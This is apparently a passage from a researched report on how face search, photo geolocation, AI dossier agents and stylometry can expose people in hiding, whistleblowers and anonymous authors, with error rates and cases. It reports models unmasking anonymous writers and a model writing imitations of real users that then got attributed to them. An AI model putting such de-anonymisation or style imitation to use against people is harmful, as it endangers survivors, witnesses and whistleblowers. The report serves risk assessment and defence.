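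A false match could be as dangerous as an accurate one for someone whom a criminal group suspects of being an undercover officer. If the agent confused the suspect with a namesake who had trained as a police officer, the group might attack a person with no connection to the police.

The agent qualified at least some of its claims. In the dossier that exposed the affair, it wrote that the current relationship "may run back to 2017". Such wording helps a careful reader, but it is easy to overlook in a document the length of a long magazine article, particularly for an angry reader who wants an answer.

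### People who are trying not to be found

None of these tests was done on people in hiding, so the volunteers' results probably overstate what an agent would find about a careful survivor. The volunteers had agreed to take part, and nothing suggests that they had spent years keeping their addresses out of records or asking their families not to post about them. Someone who has done that leaves less for an agent to find. Wen and Li's experiments with artificial interviews also suggest this, since their agents mostly failed when the right person's name never came up in a search.

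An abuser, though, would start out knowing far more about her than the agent knew about the volunteers. The experiment tested neither that kind of knowledge nor precautions like hers, so how far the knowledge would make up for the precautions is unknown.

The results apply even less directly to a witness with a new identity. A search for the old name would produce a dossier on the old life, probably with little from after the move. The dossier could still help a seeker, because it might list the relatives and friends the witness is most tempted to stay in touch with. The seeker would then have to connect the old identity with the new one, which was not part of the agent's task.

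The researchers tested one defense on a single volunteer. They planted small, reversible false details, such as thanks to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, a different birth year and home town on a social network, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent compared these with other sources and reported that its target was deliberately obscuring the record. Only the invented girlfriend slowed it down, and investigating her used 5% more of the budget.

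For a protected person, a failed decoy, such as a wrong birth year, may be worse than none, because the seeker learns that there is something to hide. But the agent could compare the false details with the true ones, which were still online. Police who build a cover for an officer try to supply a whole consistent history and keep the real one out of reach, which is much harder to see through.

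## Can a photograph reveal who someone is or where they are?

The dossier agent started from a name, but someone who has only a photograph can use face search to find other pictures of the same person, one of which may have a name attached. Someone who knows the name but not the place can try photo geolocation, which uses what a picture shows to infer where it was taken. Face search is the greater threat to relocated witnesses and undercover officers, because they keep their faces when they change their names.

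### How face search works

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face-recognition software, breaks the process into steps:

1. The software finds the face in the photograph and aligns it.
2. A neural network turns the face into an embedding, so that two pictures of one person should give similar lists of numbers.
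3. The software compares this embedding with the stored embedding of every face in its gallery, the collection it searches, and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It returns the gallery pictures with the highest scores, in order.

A picture in a face search database can come with a name, a web link, a flight record or only a note such as "unknown person, seen in London on this date". Face search can therefore link two pictures of an unnamed person. If a third picture of that person has a name attached, that name identifies them in the other two as well.

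A similarity score is a number on the developer's own scale, not a probability. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold below which the system reports no match. An airline boarding gate needs a high threshold because no one checks each match. Police investigators often set no threshold and look through the top candidates themselves.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* defines two error rates. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them above the threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return someone. This rate is the FPIR in Lermen and colleagues' formula. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

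### What a billion faces does to the odds

Apple claims that its software for unlocking a phone by face wrongly matches two strangers about once in a million comparisons. At that rate, a search of a billion faces would produce about 1,000 false matches, in addition to any true ones, because it makes a billion comparisons instead of the one needed to unlock a phone.

The best systems do better than this on good pictures. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of 2024 slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, reports that one American developer cut its algorithms' miss rate from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023, searching 1.6 million people with false alarms in 1% of searches. That is about one false match in 160 million comparisons. Applying that rate to larger galleries is a rough extrapolation, partly because some algorithms adjust their scores to keep false alarms steady as a gallery grows.

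| Faces in the gallery | False matches at one in a million | False matches at one in 160 million |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million (NIST's largest test) | 12 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | about 6 |
| 70 billion | 70,000 | about 440 |

The bottom row shows the trade news site Biometric Update's figure for the gallery of Clearview AI, which sells face search to police. The figure of 70 billion pictures overstates the number of strangers, since many people must appear in more than one picture.

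Ranking helps because a true match usually scores higher than the look-alikes. But if the gallery has no picture of the person sought, a look-alike ranks first, and the score alone may not reveal the error. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately than Score Thresholding* (2026) finds that agreement on who ranks first is a better sign that the person is in the gallery than a high score is.

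Even if a search returns 1,000 false matches, a few known facts can rule out many of them. If the false matches were spread evenly across the world's population, about ten would live in Germany, about five of those would be women, and perhaps one would be within five years of the right age. Real look-alikes tend to share the target's sex, age and ancestry, so those filters remove fewer of them than this calculation suggests. A home town, a workplace or a friend standing next to the person would still help. The outcome of a search this large therefore depends heavily on checking the matches against such facts.

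### How accurate the best systems are

Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it using other photographs of himself. Ten algorithms returned the portrait first, with a high score, from pictures including one taken 17 years later and one in full profile. Among the hardest pictures, one returned the portrait first but with a weak score, one led only a single algorithm to the portrait, which it ranked fifteenth, and one failed with all of them. The test covers one man whose gallery portrait was good, but a witness's old employee badge or wedding picture may be just as good.

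IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in NIST's one-to-many search of 12 million mugshot identities, and that it had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. The vendor's announcement gives no error rates, but NIST (2019) had already found that, with good portraits, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first among 12 million in only about 0.1% of searches. Algorithms this accurate rarely miss a clear picture of an adult, so the remaining errors matter most to people hoping to stay hidden.

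Ageing causes some errors in face searches. Grother and his NIST colleagues tested Clearview's February 2024 algorithm on 3.8 million searches of travellers' photographs. The algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who were first photographed as teenagers and searched for ten years later. Searches worked best for people first photographed between 30 and 60. Ageing therefore gives some protection to a child who goes into hiding, but much less to a parent who hides with them.

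Poor pictures cause more misses. In 2019 NIST also found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match, so a human had to decide. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested artificially generated faces and found that blur, low resolution and a turned head increased both misses and false matches, especially for marginalized race and gender groups. At their worst, misses were about 20 times as common as false matches.

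The evidence on whether poor pictures cause false matches is mixed. The same study concluded that false matches were most likely when image quality seemed ideal, but Grother shows a face only 32 pixels wide that scored high against the wrong person. Either way, someone who gets a confident-looking result from a face search on a tiny, blurred crop has little reason to trust it.

### Who gets mistaken for whom

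The same threshold produces very different error rates for different groups. In one example from NIST, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for eastern European women, about 19 times as common for West African women, and at most three times as common for the other groups.

Part of this gap comes from who was in the gallery, since more people who look alike means more chances for a false match. NIST warns that the ratios do not carry over to other galleries. But its gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 eastern European women, and a difference of about 3.4 times cannot explain a ratio of 200. West African women also had a higher rate than eastern European women, even though the gallery held only 10,675 of them. If false matches rise in proportion to the number of women in the gallery from the same region, East Asian and West African women each still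 had at least 50 times as many per woman in the gallery as eastern European women did.

Direct comparisons of two photographs show the same pattern. In Grother's slides, one algorithm was set to make about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, it made one in 24,000 when both men were born in eastern Europe, but about one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. Miss rates differ much less by country of birth. In Grother and colleagues' example, the highest was about three and a half times the lowest, and both were around half a percent or below.

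When the false match rate is higher, a search for a protected person returns more strangers, which gives her some cover if the seeker cannot tell her apart from them. But those strangers are more likely to look like her, and the seeker may visit one of them instead.

A face search can also find a person's relatives. When Grother and colleagues searched 12 million mugshots for a match to a photograph of a co-worker's sister, ten algorithms ranked the co-worker first, with a weak score. Someone with a photograph of a woman who has kept every picture of herself offline could use such a search to find her sister, who may know where she lives.

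### The second check

People usually provide the second check, and they are often bad at it. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), which tests people on low-resolution faces, describes the usual police procedure, in which an examiner compares the photograph with the candidate list and picks a lead, and a second examiner may then compare the two pictures directly. The paper notes that researchers understand how image quality affects software better than how it affects these examiners. Grother and colleagues summarize a 2018 experiment in which trained examiners, reviewers and people with unusual natural skill at faces performed about equally well as groups, but individuals within every group varied widely, and some were perfect.

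New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks, an innocent man, after a face search returned his picture. Grother and colleagues later put Parks's picture in a gallery of 12 million and searched it with the suspect's photograph. Five algorithms ranked Parks first, each with a weak score. The software had found the person who looked most like the suspect, and the police failed to rule him out. In another case, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission reported that a face-recognition system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had produced thousands of false matches.

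An abuser looking for his former wife can check face-search results much better than a police examiner can, because most people are far better at recognizing a face they know well than at comparing two photographs of strangers. He could look through 1,000 results in under an hour and recognize her. Criminals who worked alongside an informer for years have the same advantage. Tests with strangers' faces therefore probably understate the danger from people the target once knew. A hired searcher or an AI agent would lack that familiarity and have to rely on the surrounding facts.

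### Who can run a search

Clearview AI collected its face photos from the public internet and sells access mainly to government agencies. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement is a customer, and a leaked document obtained by the news site 404 Media lists face-recognition apps among the tools available across that agency, according to Techdirt. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on Clearview and its rivals, describes the company as a test of Europe's data protection rules that is going badly.

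Face search also finds people who need help. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) announced that 34 children and teenagers reported missing had been located in an operation with the National Child Protection Task Force. Clearview benefits from taking credit, and the total does not show how many were found through face search. Police are still interested in this use. Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) reported that the U.S. Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six accounts for missing-person investigations after already using the service for months.

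PimEyes offers face search to the public. In Fortune's *After Clearview, more bad actors in A.I. facial recognition might show up* (2021), a reporter describes uploading a webcam picture and getting back a dozen correct matches and "a bunch that were not me". The company presents the service as a way for people to check where their own faces appear. Michigan Public (2023) reported that critics called it a tool for stalkers, and that its results included people in the background of restaurant and concert pictures, many of whom did not know the pictures existed.

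In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, which combined face search with smart glasses. It sent video from Meta camera glasses to software that used PimEyes to look for matching pictures, a language model to pick out a name, and people-search sites to look for an address and phone number. They showed it working on strangers in public and said they would not release the code. They published no error rate, so the demonstration shows that the system can work but not how often. This matters particularly for undercover officers, because a suspect could start a search during a conversation without taking out a phone.

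### From a face to a life

Clearview has been testing a tool that automates the work after a facial recognition match. WIRED first reported the details in September 2026. According to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*, which retells WIRED's report, the tool, called InquiryIQ, starts from a face match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, accounts and associates, then organizes them for an investigator. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes this as a move from face recognition towards research on a person's identity, background and associates.

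Clearview says that InquiryIQ is a prototype that no police force has received, and that a person would have to verify its output. It calls the tool an "analyst assistant" and argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator reached a conclusion. That would be a benefit, since a log of searches is easier to audit than an officer's memory.

If a face search returns the wrong person, an accurate profile of that person can easily look like confirmation. Suppose the search returns a look-alike named Anna Weber. An agent then correctly finds Anna Weber's employer, street and friends, but none of this confirms that she is the woman in the photograph. Checking the match requires a fact that the investigator knew about the woman in the photograph before the name turned up, such as a tattoo, her town or where she was on a particular date.

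Tests of Paleka and colleagues' agent have already shown how much information such a tool could add once it has the right name. If someone built a public version, a seeker could go from one photograph to a list of relatives in a single request. This is an inference from two separate tests, because nobody has published results for the whole process.

### A fugitive in Berlin and a cartel founder's reviews

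The best-known case of a face search finding someone in hiding is that of Daniela Klette, an alleged member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing militant group that carried out killings and bombings in West Germany. She had been living underground for about three decades when, in 2023, journalists making a podcast for the German public broadcaster ARD asked Michael Colborne of the investigative group Bellingcat for help. Colborne ran an old wanted photograph through PimEyes and, in about half an hour, found pictures of an older woman at a Berlin club for capoeira, a Brazilian martial art. The club knew her by another name. The podcasters visited the club but did not find her.

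Police arrested Klette at her flat in the Kreuzberg district on 26 February 2024. They credited a tip from a member of the public in November 2023, and have not said that the podcasters' search led to it. The case is good evidence that a public tool could link a decades-old picture to a new identity, but it doesn't do much to show that face search caused the arrest.

The pictures that exposed Klette came from an ordinary hobby. A relocated witness who joins a choir or a running club takes the same risk, and the witness's enemies can use the same website the journalists used.

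In 2024 Bellingcat and *The Sunday Times* reported that Christy Kinahan, founder of an Irish drug cartel, had posted many Google reviews of hotels and restaurants under an alias, and they used the reviews to reconstruct his travels. The United States had offered up to five million dollars for information on him and two of his sons. The investigation relied more on places than on faces, and the reporters needed no AI to locate the places because each review named one.

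Both investigations served the public, and a rule that stopped everyone from linking faces and places would also have stopped the reporters. That is a serious argument against simply banning the methods. Restricting public access to the tools would have blocked the PimEyes search for Klette, but anyone could still have read Kinahan's reviews.

### Where a picture was taken

Working out where a photo was taken used to require a specialist or an enthusiast. Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, can now do it in response to an ordinary question by combining many small clues. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on defending against them, gives the most weight to evidence such as landmarks, visible text, architecture, road signs, vegetation, terrain and transport. To imitate a capable attacker, it merged several analyses of one picture into a single answer, favoring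 concrete evidence over guesswork and giving preference to clues that several analyses agreed on. None of this uses the location data that phones can store in a photo's file. Researchers usually remove that data before testing, as *Where on Earth?* (2025) did for its benchmark.

AI systems' errors in locating photographs have fallen quickly over ten years. In 2016 Google researchers tested a system called PlaNet in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where street photographs were taken. Its median error was 1,132 km, against 2,321 km for ten well-travelled people. In 2023 a Stanford team's system, PIGEON, cut the median error in the same kind of game to about 44 km, though it saw four views of each place rather than one. In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 model on 50 photographs of people in everyday settings. The model placed 60% of them within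 one mile (1.6 km) of where they were taken. Street layout and front-yard design were among the most useful clues.

These numbers come from different pictures, so they can't be read as one steady trend, and fifty hand-picked photographs are a small sample. On a broader set of benchmarks, *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested had some ability to locate photographs. They did best on pictures like those people post on social media and struggled with less distinctive scenes. This is a risk for people in hiding, because their friends mostly post pictures of the first kind.

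*Where or Who?* (2026) reports in its subtitle that "photographer leakage" flips the rankings of these systems. If one photographer's pictures appear in both the training data and the test, a system can score well by picking up the photographer's habits instead of learning the place. It would then perform worse on a stranger's picture than its score suggests.

A circle with a one-mile radius covers about eight square kilometres. In a city with 4,000 people per square kilometre, about 30,000 people live in that area. An abuser could not visit them all but would know which part of town to watch. In a village, the same circle might contain a few dozen houses. Someone who already knows that the victim moved near her aunt needs a much less precise location than someone starting from nothing.

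Repeated posting is a greater risk than any single picture. Suppose each picture has a 5% chance of giving away the neighbourhood. If those chances are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 pictures will do so. In practice, more pictures of the same kitchen would add little risk compared with pictures from different walks around the neighbourhood.

Models should do much worse on indoor pictures, which lack most of the clues listed above, although this is an inference from their weaker results on indistinct scenes. The exceptions are pictures that show a window, a letter on the table or a regional product on a shelf. These exceptions matter for survivors' and shelters' photographs, where even a child's school badge could be enough to reveal a location.

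### Refusals and disguised pictures

Some AI assistants decline to locate a picture of a private person, but developers have difficulty deciding which requests to refuse, because "Where was this taken?" is usually a question about a holiday or a news photograph. In late 2025, *Where on Earth?* still listed teaching models when to decline requests for precise locations as future work. It also suggested audit trails for models that search the web to locate a picture. Neither measure would reach open-weight models. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities* found that closed commercial models were the most accurate, but that open-weight models were also capable enough to matter. A refusal by the best assistant therefore stops a casual seeker, but a determined one can use an open-weight model and lose some precision.

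Another approach is to change the picture before posting it. *GeoCloak* (2026) uses an AI agent to alter clues at the edges of the scene while keeping what the picture is about. *Hiding in Plain Sight* also uses an image-generating model. Three experts rated how natural its results looked, which is too few to show whether ordinary viewers would notice the changes. Both methods would help someone who remembers to use them on every picture, but not with pictures that a relative posts or a stranger has already copied. A face search on the altered picture would also work as well as before, unless the edit changed the face.

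## Can writing style identify an anonymous author?

Lermen and colleagues matched accounts largely through details people let slip about their lives. A careful writer can leave out their job, town and friends but still has writing habits, which stylometry measures to identify or compare authors. The traditional method counts function words such as "the", "of" and "to", because writers use them constantly and rarely think about them. Other methods measure punctuation, sentence length, spelling, vocabulary and the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

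Similar subject matter can be mistaken for similar style. Suppose somebody leaks a memo about drug shortages at a hospital, and the hospital compares it with emails from a pharmacist and a nurse. The pharmacist's emails mention drugs all the time, so a program that counts every word will point to the pharmacist, whoever wrote the memo. Function words, such as "the" and "of", depend less on the subject, but their pattern shows up only in a fairly long text. Genre causes a similar problem, since most people write differently to a regulator than to a friend.

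### Suspects, pairs and crowds

Stylometry can mean choosing among known suspects, deciding whether two texts share an author, or searching for an author among an open-ended group of people. A method can do well at one of these tasks and fail at another.

Identifying an anonymous author by writing style is easiest when there are only a few suspects. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which the open-weight model Llama 3 was given one writing sample from each of ten authors. It picked the right author for about 85% of film reviews and blog posts, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

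The experiment assumed that one of the ten had written the text, which an investigator often can't know. Zhang and Zhang (2026) dropped that assumption in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*. Half of the news articles in their test came from the targeted journalists and half from other people. Their AI agent, which ran on a model from April 2025, calculated figures for each text, such as average sentence length, number of different words, amount of punctuation and a readability score. The model then used these figures to judge whether the same person had written two texts.

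F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. With 500 sample articles per journalist, the agent's F1 score was 0.83 for one target, 0.60 for three and 0.36 for ten. With only ten samples, the score for one target fell to 0.67. Without the figures, the model did worse, and in early trials it kept concluding that any two articles differed in style.

The agent scored 0.83 on a test in which the target had written half the articles, but its attributions would be less reliable if the target had written only a small share. If it was equally likely to err on the target's articles and on other people's, it wrongly attributed about 17% of other people's articles to the target. At that rate, among 1,000 unsigned articles of which the target wrote ten, it would find about eight and wrongly flag about 170.

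*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested how well 47 language and embedding models, none specially trained for the task, could judge whether two texts share an author. The texts were in ten languages. The best model had an equal error rate of 7.6%, meaning it wrongly matched 7.6% of pairs by different authors and wrongly separated 7.6% of pairs by the same author. Many of the different-author pairs must have been in different languages, which makes them easy to separate, so this figure probably overstates the model's accuracy. Even at this rate, comparing one anonymous text with all 21,808 texts in the test collection would produce about 1,650 false matches.

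Identifying an author by style is much harder when there are many candidates. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues tested software on blogs by 100,000 authors. Its first guess was right about a fifth of the time. When they set it to skip doubtful cases, more than 80% of its guesses were right, but it identified only about half as many authors.

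Picking an author out of a large crowd by writing style remains hard for newer models. Huang and colleagues gave each model one text and had it rank 21,808 candidate texts. The best model ranked a text by the same author in its top five 25.8% of the time. These models compared single texts, whereas the 2012 software learned each author's habits from a whole blog. Zhang and Zhang's agent named the right journalist for 7.8% of articles when it had a database of journalists' work that they had collected in advance. Without the database, it never named the right journalist, because its web searches found 20 candidates that included the right one only 1.2% of the time.

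### When the subject or genre changes

Some of the apparent success at recognizing style probably comes from subject matter. In the test by Huang and colleagues, a simple program compared texts by their shared strings of three to five characters, giving more weight to rare ones. It put the right author in its top five 19.7% of the time, not far behind the best model's 25.8%. These strings reflect a subject's vocabulary as well as habits of spelling and punctuation. The models' best result also varied widely by genre, from 83.8% for research papers to 23.6% for social media posts and 11.9% for product reviews. Researchers tend to return to one subject for years, which probably explains much of the high figure for their papers.

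Someone trying to identify an author often has to compare different kinds of writing, such as a leaked report and a suspect's emails. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, trained language models for this case, choosing examples to teach the models to recognize a writer's habits and ignore the subject. On two difficult tests, their system put the right author in its top eight 22 and 34 percentage points more often than the best earlier system, which must therefore have left the right author out of its top eight in at least 22% and 34% of cases.

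Zhang and Zhang reported no results for matching across genres, so their scores provide little evidence about whether an employer could identify a whistleblower by comparing a single formal complaint with years of routine emails.

### Models that already know the author

In April 2026, several journalists found that a chatbot could name them from a passage of their writing, without a list of suspects or writing samples to compare. Kelsey Piper described the first of these tests in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other well-known commentators. Claude also named her from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier and from about 500 words of a fantasy novel. A friend got the same result for the column on his own computer, so Claude was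 not using her account details.

Megan McArdle, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished novel to name her, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that Tom Chivers got a similar result with part of his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because the model may have been trained on the book.

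All three write for a living. When Piper tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, Claude could not identify them. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it named Piper and another member of the group instead. People pick up phrasing from their friends, so a wrong guess can still name someone the author knows. If the author is a whistleblower, suspicion could fall on a colleague.

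*Claude doesn't know who you are*, by a minor blogger whom Opus 4.7 had often identified, reports that Opus 4.8 refused more often and never guessed right. Readers who tried the same test got mixed results and could not tell whether Anthropic had trained the model to withhold guesses or the model had become worse at the task.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested newer models on 18,677 texts. Each model saw one text at a time and had to name its author without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. The largest set was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorized the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of these reviews.

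But the models had probably been trained on plenty of the reviewers' other work. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. It also correctly attributed 4% of short stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads and all of those by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there.

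A prolific hobbyist who isn't famous can be as easy to identify from their writing as a novelist. On new Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, 13% of those by people with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% of those by people with none. A model might also be able to link someone's new account in a forum to their old one there, though Desai and colleagues did not test that.

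Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning setting from lowest to highest also increased its accuracy on accounts only slightly familiar to it, from 8% to 38%. The result is based on 19 accounts, but it suggests that an author the model fails to identify at its default setting could still be identified at a higher one.

A model without such knowledge, or writing samples to compare, has little basis for identifying an author. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave three open-weight models a text and a list of anonymous author labels. The best model chose correctly 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with fifteen, compared with 33% and 7% for random guessing.

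It is harder to say how much of Fable 5.2's success comes from style, because its explanations cite both phrasing and content. Desai and colleagues tested how much the subject reveals, using 34 recent papers about language technology. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked for two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when they gave it the title and abstract, and to 76% when they gave it the full text and asked who wrote it. The full text contains more style but also more subject matter, including which earlier work the authors cite. In another set of reviews, from journals that publish them, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who had cited their own papers and 17% of the rest. Someone who disguises only their phrasing will therefore still leave clues in the content.

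Fable 5.2's reported confidence also helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It was right on 27% of the public texts overall, but on 87% of those where it reported at least 25% confidence, which were a quarter of the total. Out of 100 texts, someone who kept only those answers would get about 22 right names and three wrong ones.

### A crime novelist and the inventor of Bitcoin

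In 2013 *The Sunday Times* received a tip that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith. The newspaper asked Patrick Juola, an American computer scientist, to compare it with a book by Rowling and books by three other crime writers. Rowling was the most consistent match, but the matter was settled only when the newspaper approached her and she admitted writing the novel. The conditions were unusually good because Juola had whole novels and only four candidates, one of whom the newspaper already had reason to suspect.

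Nobody has settled who wrote as Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin. People had proposed more than 100 names over 16 years. In April 2026, the *New York Times* investigation *My quest to solve bitcoin’s great mystery* (Carreyrou and Freedman, 2026) named the British cryptographer Adam Back.

Conventional stylometry did not support the claim. The computational linguist Florian Cafiero compared the Bitcoin white paper with academic writing by 12 suspects. Back's writing was the closest match, but the American programmer Hal Finney's was almost as close. When Cafiero changed how he measured similarity, other suspects matched more closely than Back. He called both results inconclusive, and had warned that Satoshi could have altered his style to defeat such a test.

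The reporters then built their own tests using posts by more than 34,000 users of three mailing lists on cryptography and privacy. They kept the 620 people who had posted at least ten times and had discussed digital money. An AI model found 325 distinct hyphenation errors in Satoshi's writing. Back shared 67 of them, and the next closest person shared 38. Back also had the most words without synonyms in common with Satoshi, although several others who had written many more posts came close.

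These tests are weaker than they look. Before the reporters chose what to count, Carreyrou already suspected Back, partly because of his body language in a television documentary, and had read more than a thousand of his posts looking for resemblances. The hyphenation test came after conventional stylometry had failed to give a clear answer, and the more features an investigator tries, the more likely one is to favour the suspect by chance. The method also assumed that Satoshi had posted to those lists under another name, and it would have ranked someone first even if he had not. Satoshi cited Back's earlier work, so we would expect them to share some vocabulary.

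Carreyrou and Freedman had other evidence, including posts from the late 1990s in which Back outlined much of Bitcoin's design. Back denied being Satoshi more than half a dozen times in an interview and said the similarities were a coincidence. He denied it again on X after publication. According to Quartz (2026), he said his decades of work on cryptography and electronic cash explained why investigators kept finding connections. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, offered no opinion on who Satoshi was and said Carreyrou and Freedman's article was "written to be convincing".

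Satoshi could prove his identity by using a private key from one of Bitcoin's first blocks. Until someone does, this case doesn't count as a successful identification. If Back is telling the truth, the public accusation has linked him to about 1.1 million bitcoins he doesn't own, which could make him a target for robbers.

### How much text, and how few suspects?

Longer texts give better results in every test that measured length. Huang and colleagues sorted their texts by number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads.

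| Length of text | Best search result (author in the top five) | Lowest equal error rate for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 tokens | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| 11 to 100 tokens | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| 101 to 500 tokens | 43.9% | 6.0% |
| Over 500 tokens | 54.3% | 4.8% |

Search improves most after about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. Desai and colleagues also found that longer texts were easier to attribute when the model relied only on its training. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

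A paragraph or two can expose a well-known writer even without a list of suspects. Someone who has published almost nothing is at risk once a seeker has a short list of suspects and samples of each one's writing. With ten suspects and a few hundred anonymous words, the seeker would probably pick the right person more often than not. This is an inference from tests on reviews, blogs and news, and accuracy would probably drop if the samples were a different kind of writing from the anonymous text.

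A method that picks the right author from ten suspects 85% of the time would name the wrong person in about one investigation in seven, even if the author was always on the list. Someone could also imitate a colleague's style to frame them. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, giving it only the username and the forum. For 45% of the 166 accounts it had information about and could identify best, it then attributed at least one of its two imitations to the real user.

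A longer list of candidates is less of an obstacle when the model has information about the people on it. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public reviewer list, and its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so it included the true author for 84% of the reviews. Fable 5.2 therefore identified about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have found. The instructions still told it to choose from the list for the other 318 or so reviews, so any name it chose for those was wrong.

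## Can text be rewritten so that its author stays hidden?

A text can expose its author through its style or its content. Rewriting can change the style, and a language model will do that in seconds. Content is harder to disguise, because a fact that only three people knew points to those three people however someone words it. Take an invented complaint from a hospital pharmacist:

> I have run the night pharmacy at St Brannock's since the merger, and frankly it stinks. On 3 March Dr Hale told me to sign for forty vials of morphine that never reached the ward. Same trick as after the flood, when poor Joan took the blame. I wrote to the board twice. Not a word back.

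The usual first step is to take out names and dates:

> I have run the night pharmacy at [hospital] since the merger, and frankly it stinks. On [date] [doctor] told me to sign for forty vials of morphine that never reached the ward. Same trick as after the flood, when poor [colleague] took the blame. I wrote to the board twice. Not a word back.

An outsider trying to trace the rewritten complaint would have to look for a hospital that had both a merger and a flood. Anyone who works there will recognize the author at once, since only one person runs the pharmacy at night. The rewriting also removed the date and the doctor's name, which an inspector would want first.

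Next, a language model changes the style:

> The writer has managed a hospital's overnight pharmacy since the hospital merged with another. A doctor told the writer to sign for forty vials of morphine that never reached the ward. A similar incident happened after a flood, and a colleague took the blame. The writer contacted the board twice and received no reply.

Comparing this version with the pharmacist's emails would reveal much less. It keeps all the facts from the second version, but replacing "trick" with "incident" changed the meaning by removing the accusation that someone acted on purpose.

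The last step replaces the details with broader terms:

> A health worker reports signing, at a senior colleague's request, for controlled drugs that never reached patients. Something similar had happened before. The organization's leaders did not answer written complaints.

An outsider now has almost nothing to search for, but Dr Hale will remember who signed. The rewritten complaint omits the location and the name and amount of the missing drug, so a regulator could do little with it. The rewrite may also have introduced an error, because morphine that never reached the ward could have reached patients somewhere else.

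Software can make this kind of change with a fixed list of terms ordered from specific to general. One editing program tested in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) replaces a job title with the name of its sector, or deletes the title if the list has no broader term. It leaves a few job descriptions unchanged because no truthful general term exists for them.

### Disguising the style

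Researchers call rewriting a text to hide its author "authorship obfuscation," and papers on it go back to at least 2012. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) distinguishes it from paraphrasing, which may preserve the author's style. JAMDEC, one of the obfuscation systems researchers were building in 2024, had small language models write many versions of a text and then filtered them.

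General-purpose models now remove much of a writer's style even when nobody asks them to. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), rewriting by language models changed function words and vocabulary most, and more than 85% of the rewritten texts could not be matched to their originals by style. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) found that heavier rewriting removed more of the author's style, and that telling the assistant to keep the author's voice did not prevent most of the loss. But when an author's usual topics were strong evidence of who was writing, one attribution model still worked well after heavy rewriting.

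The newest attacks use content as well as style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite texts to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 then identified who wrote 10.4% of the Reddit texts, down from 16.8%. Rewriting prevented roughly a third of correct identifications on Reddit and in public reviews, and had the least effect on stories and research papers. Authors who were familiar to the models remained easier to identify.

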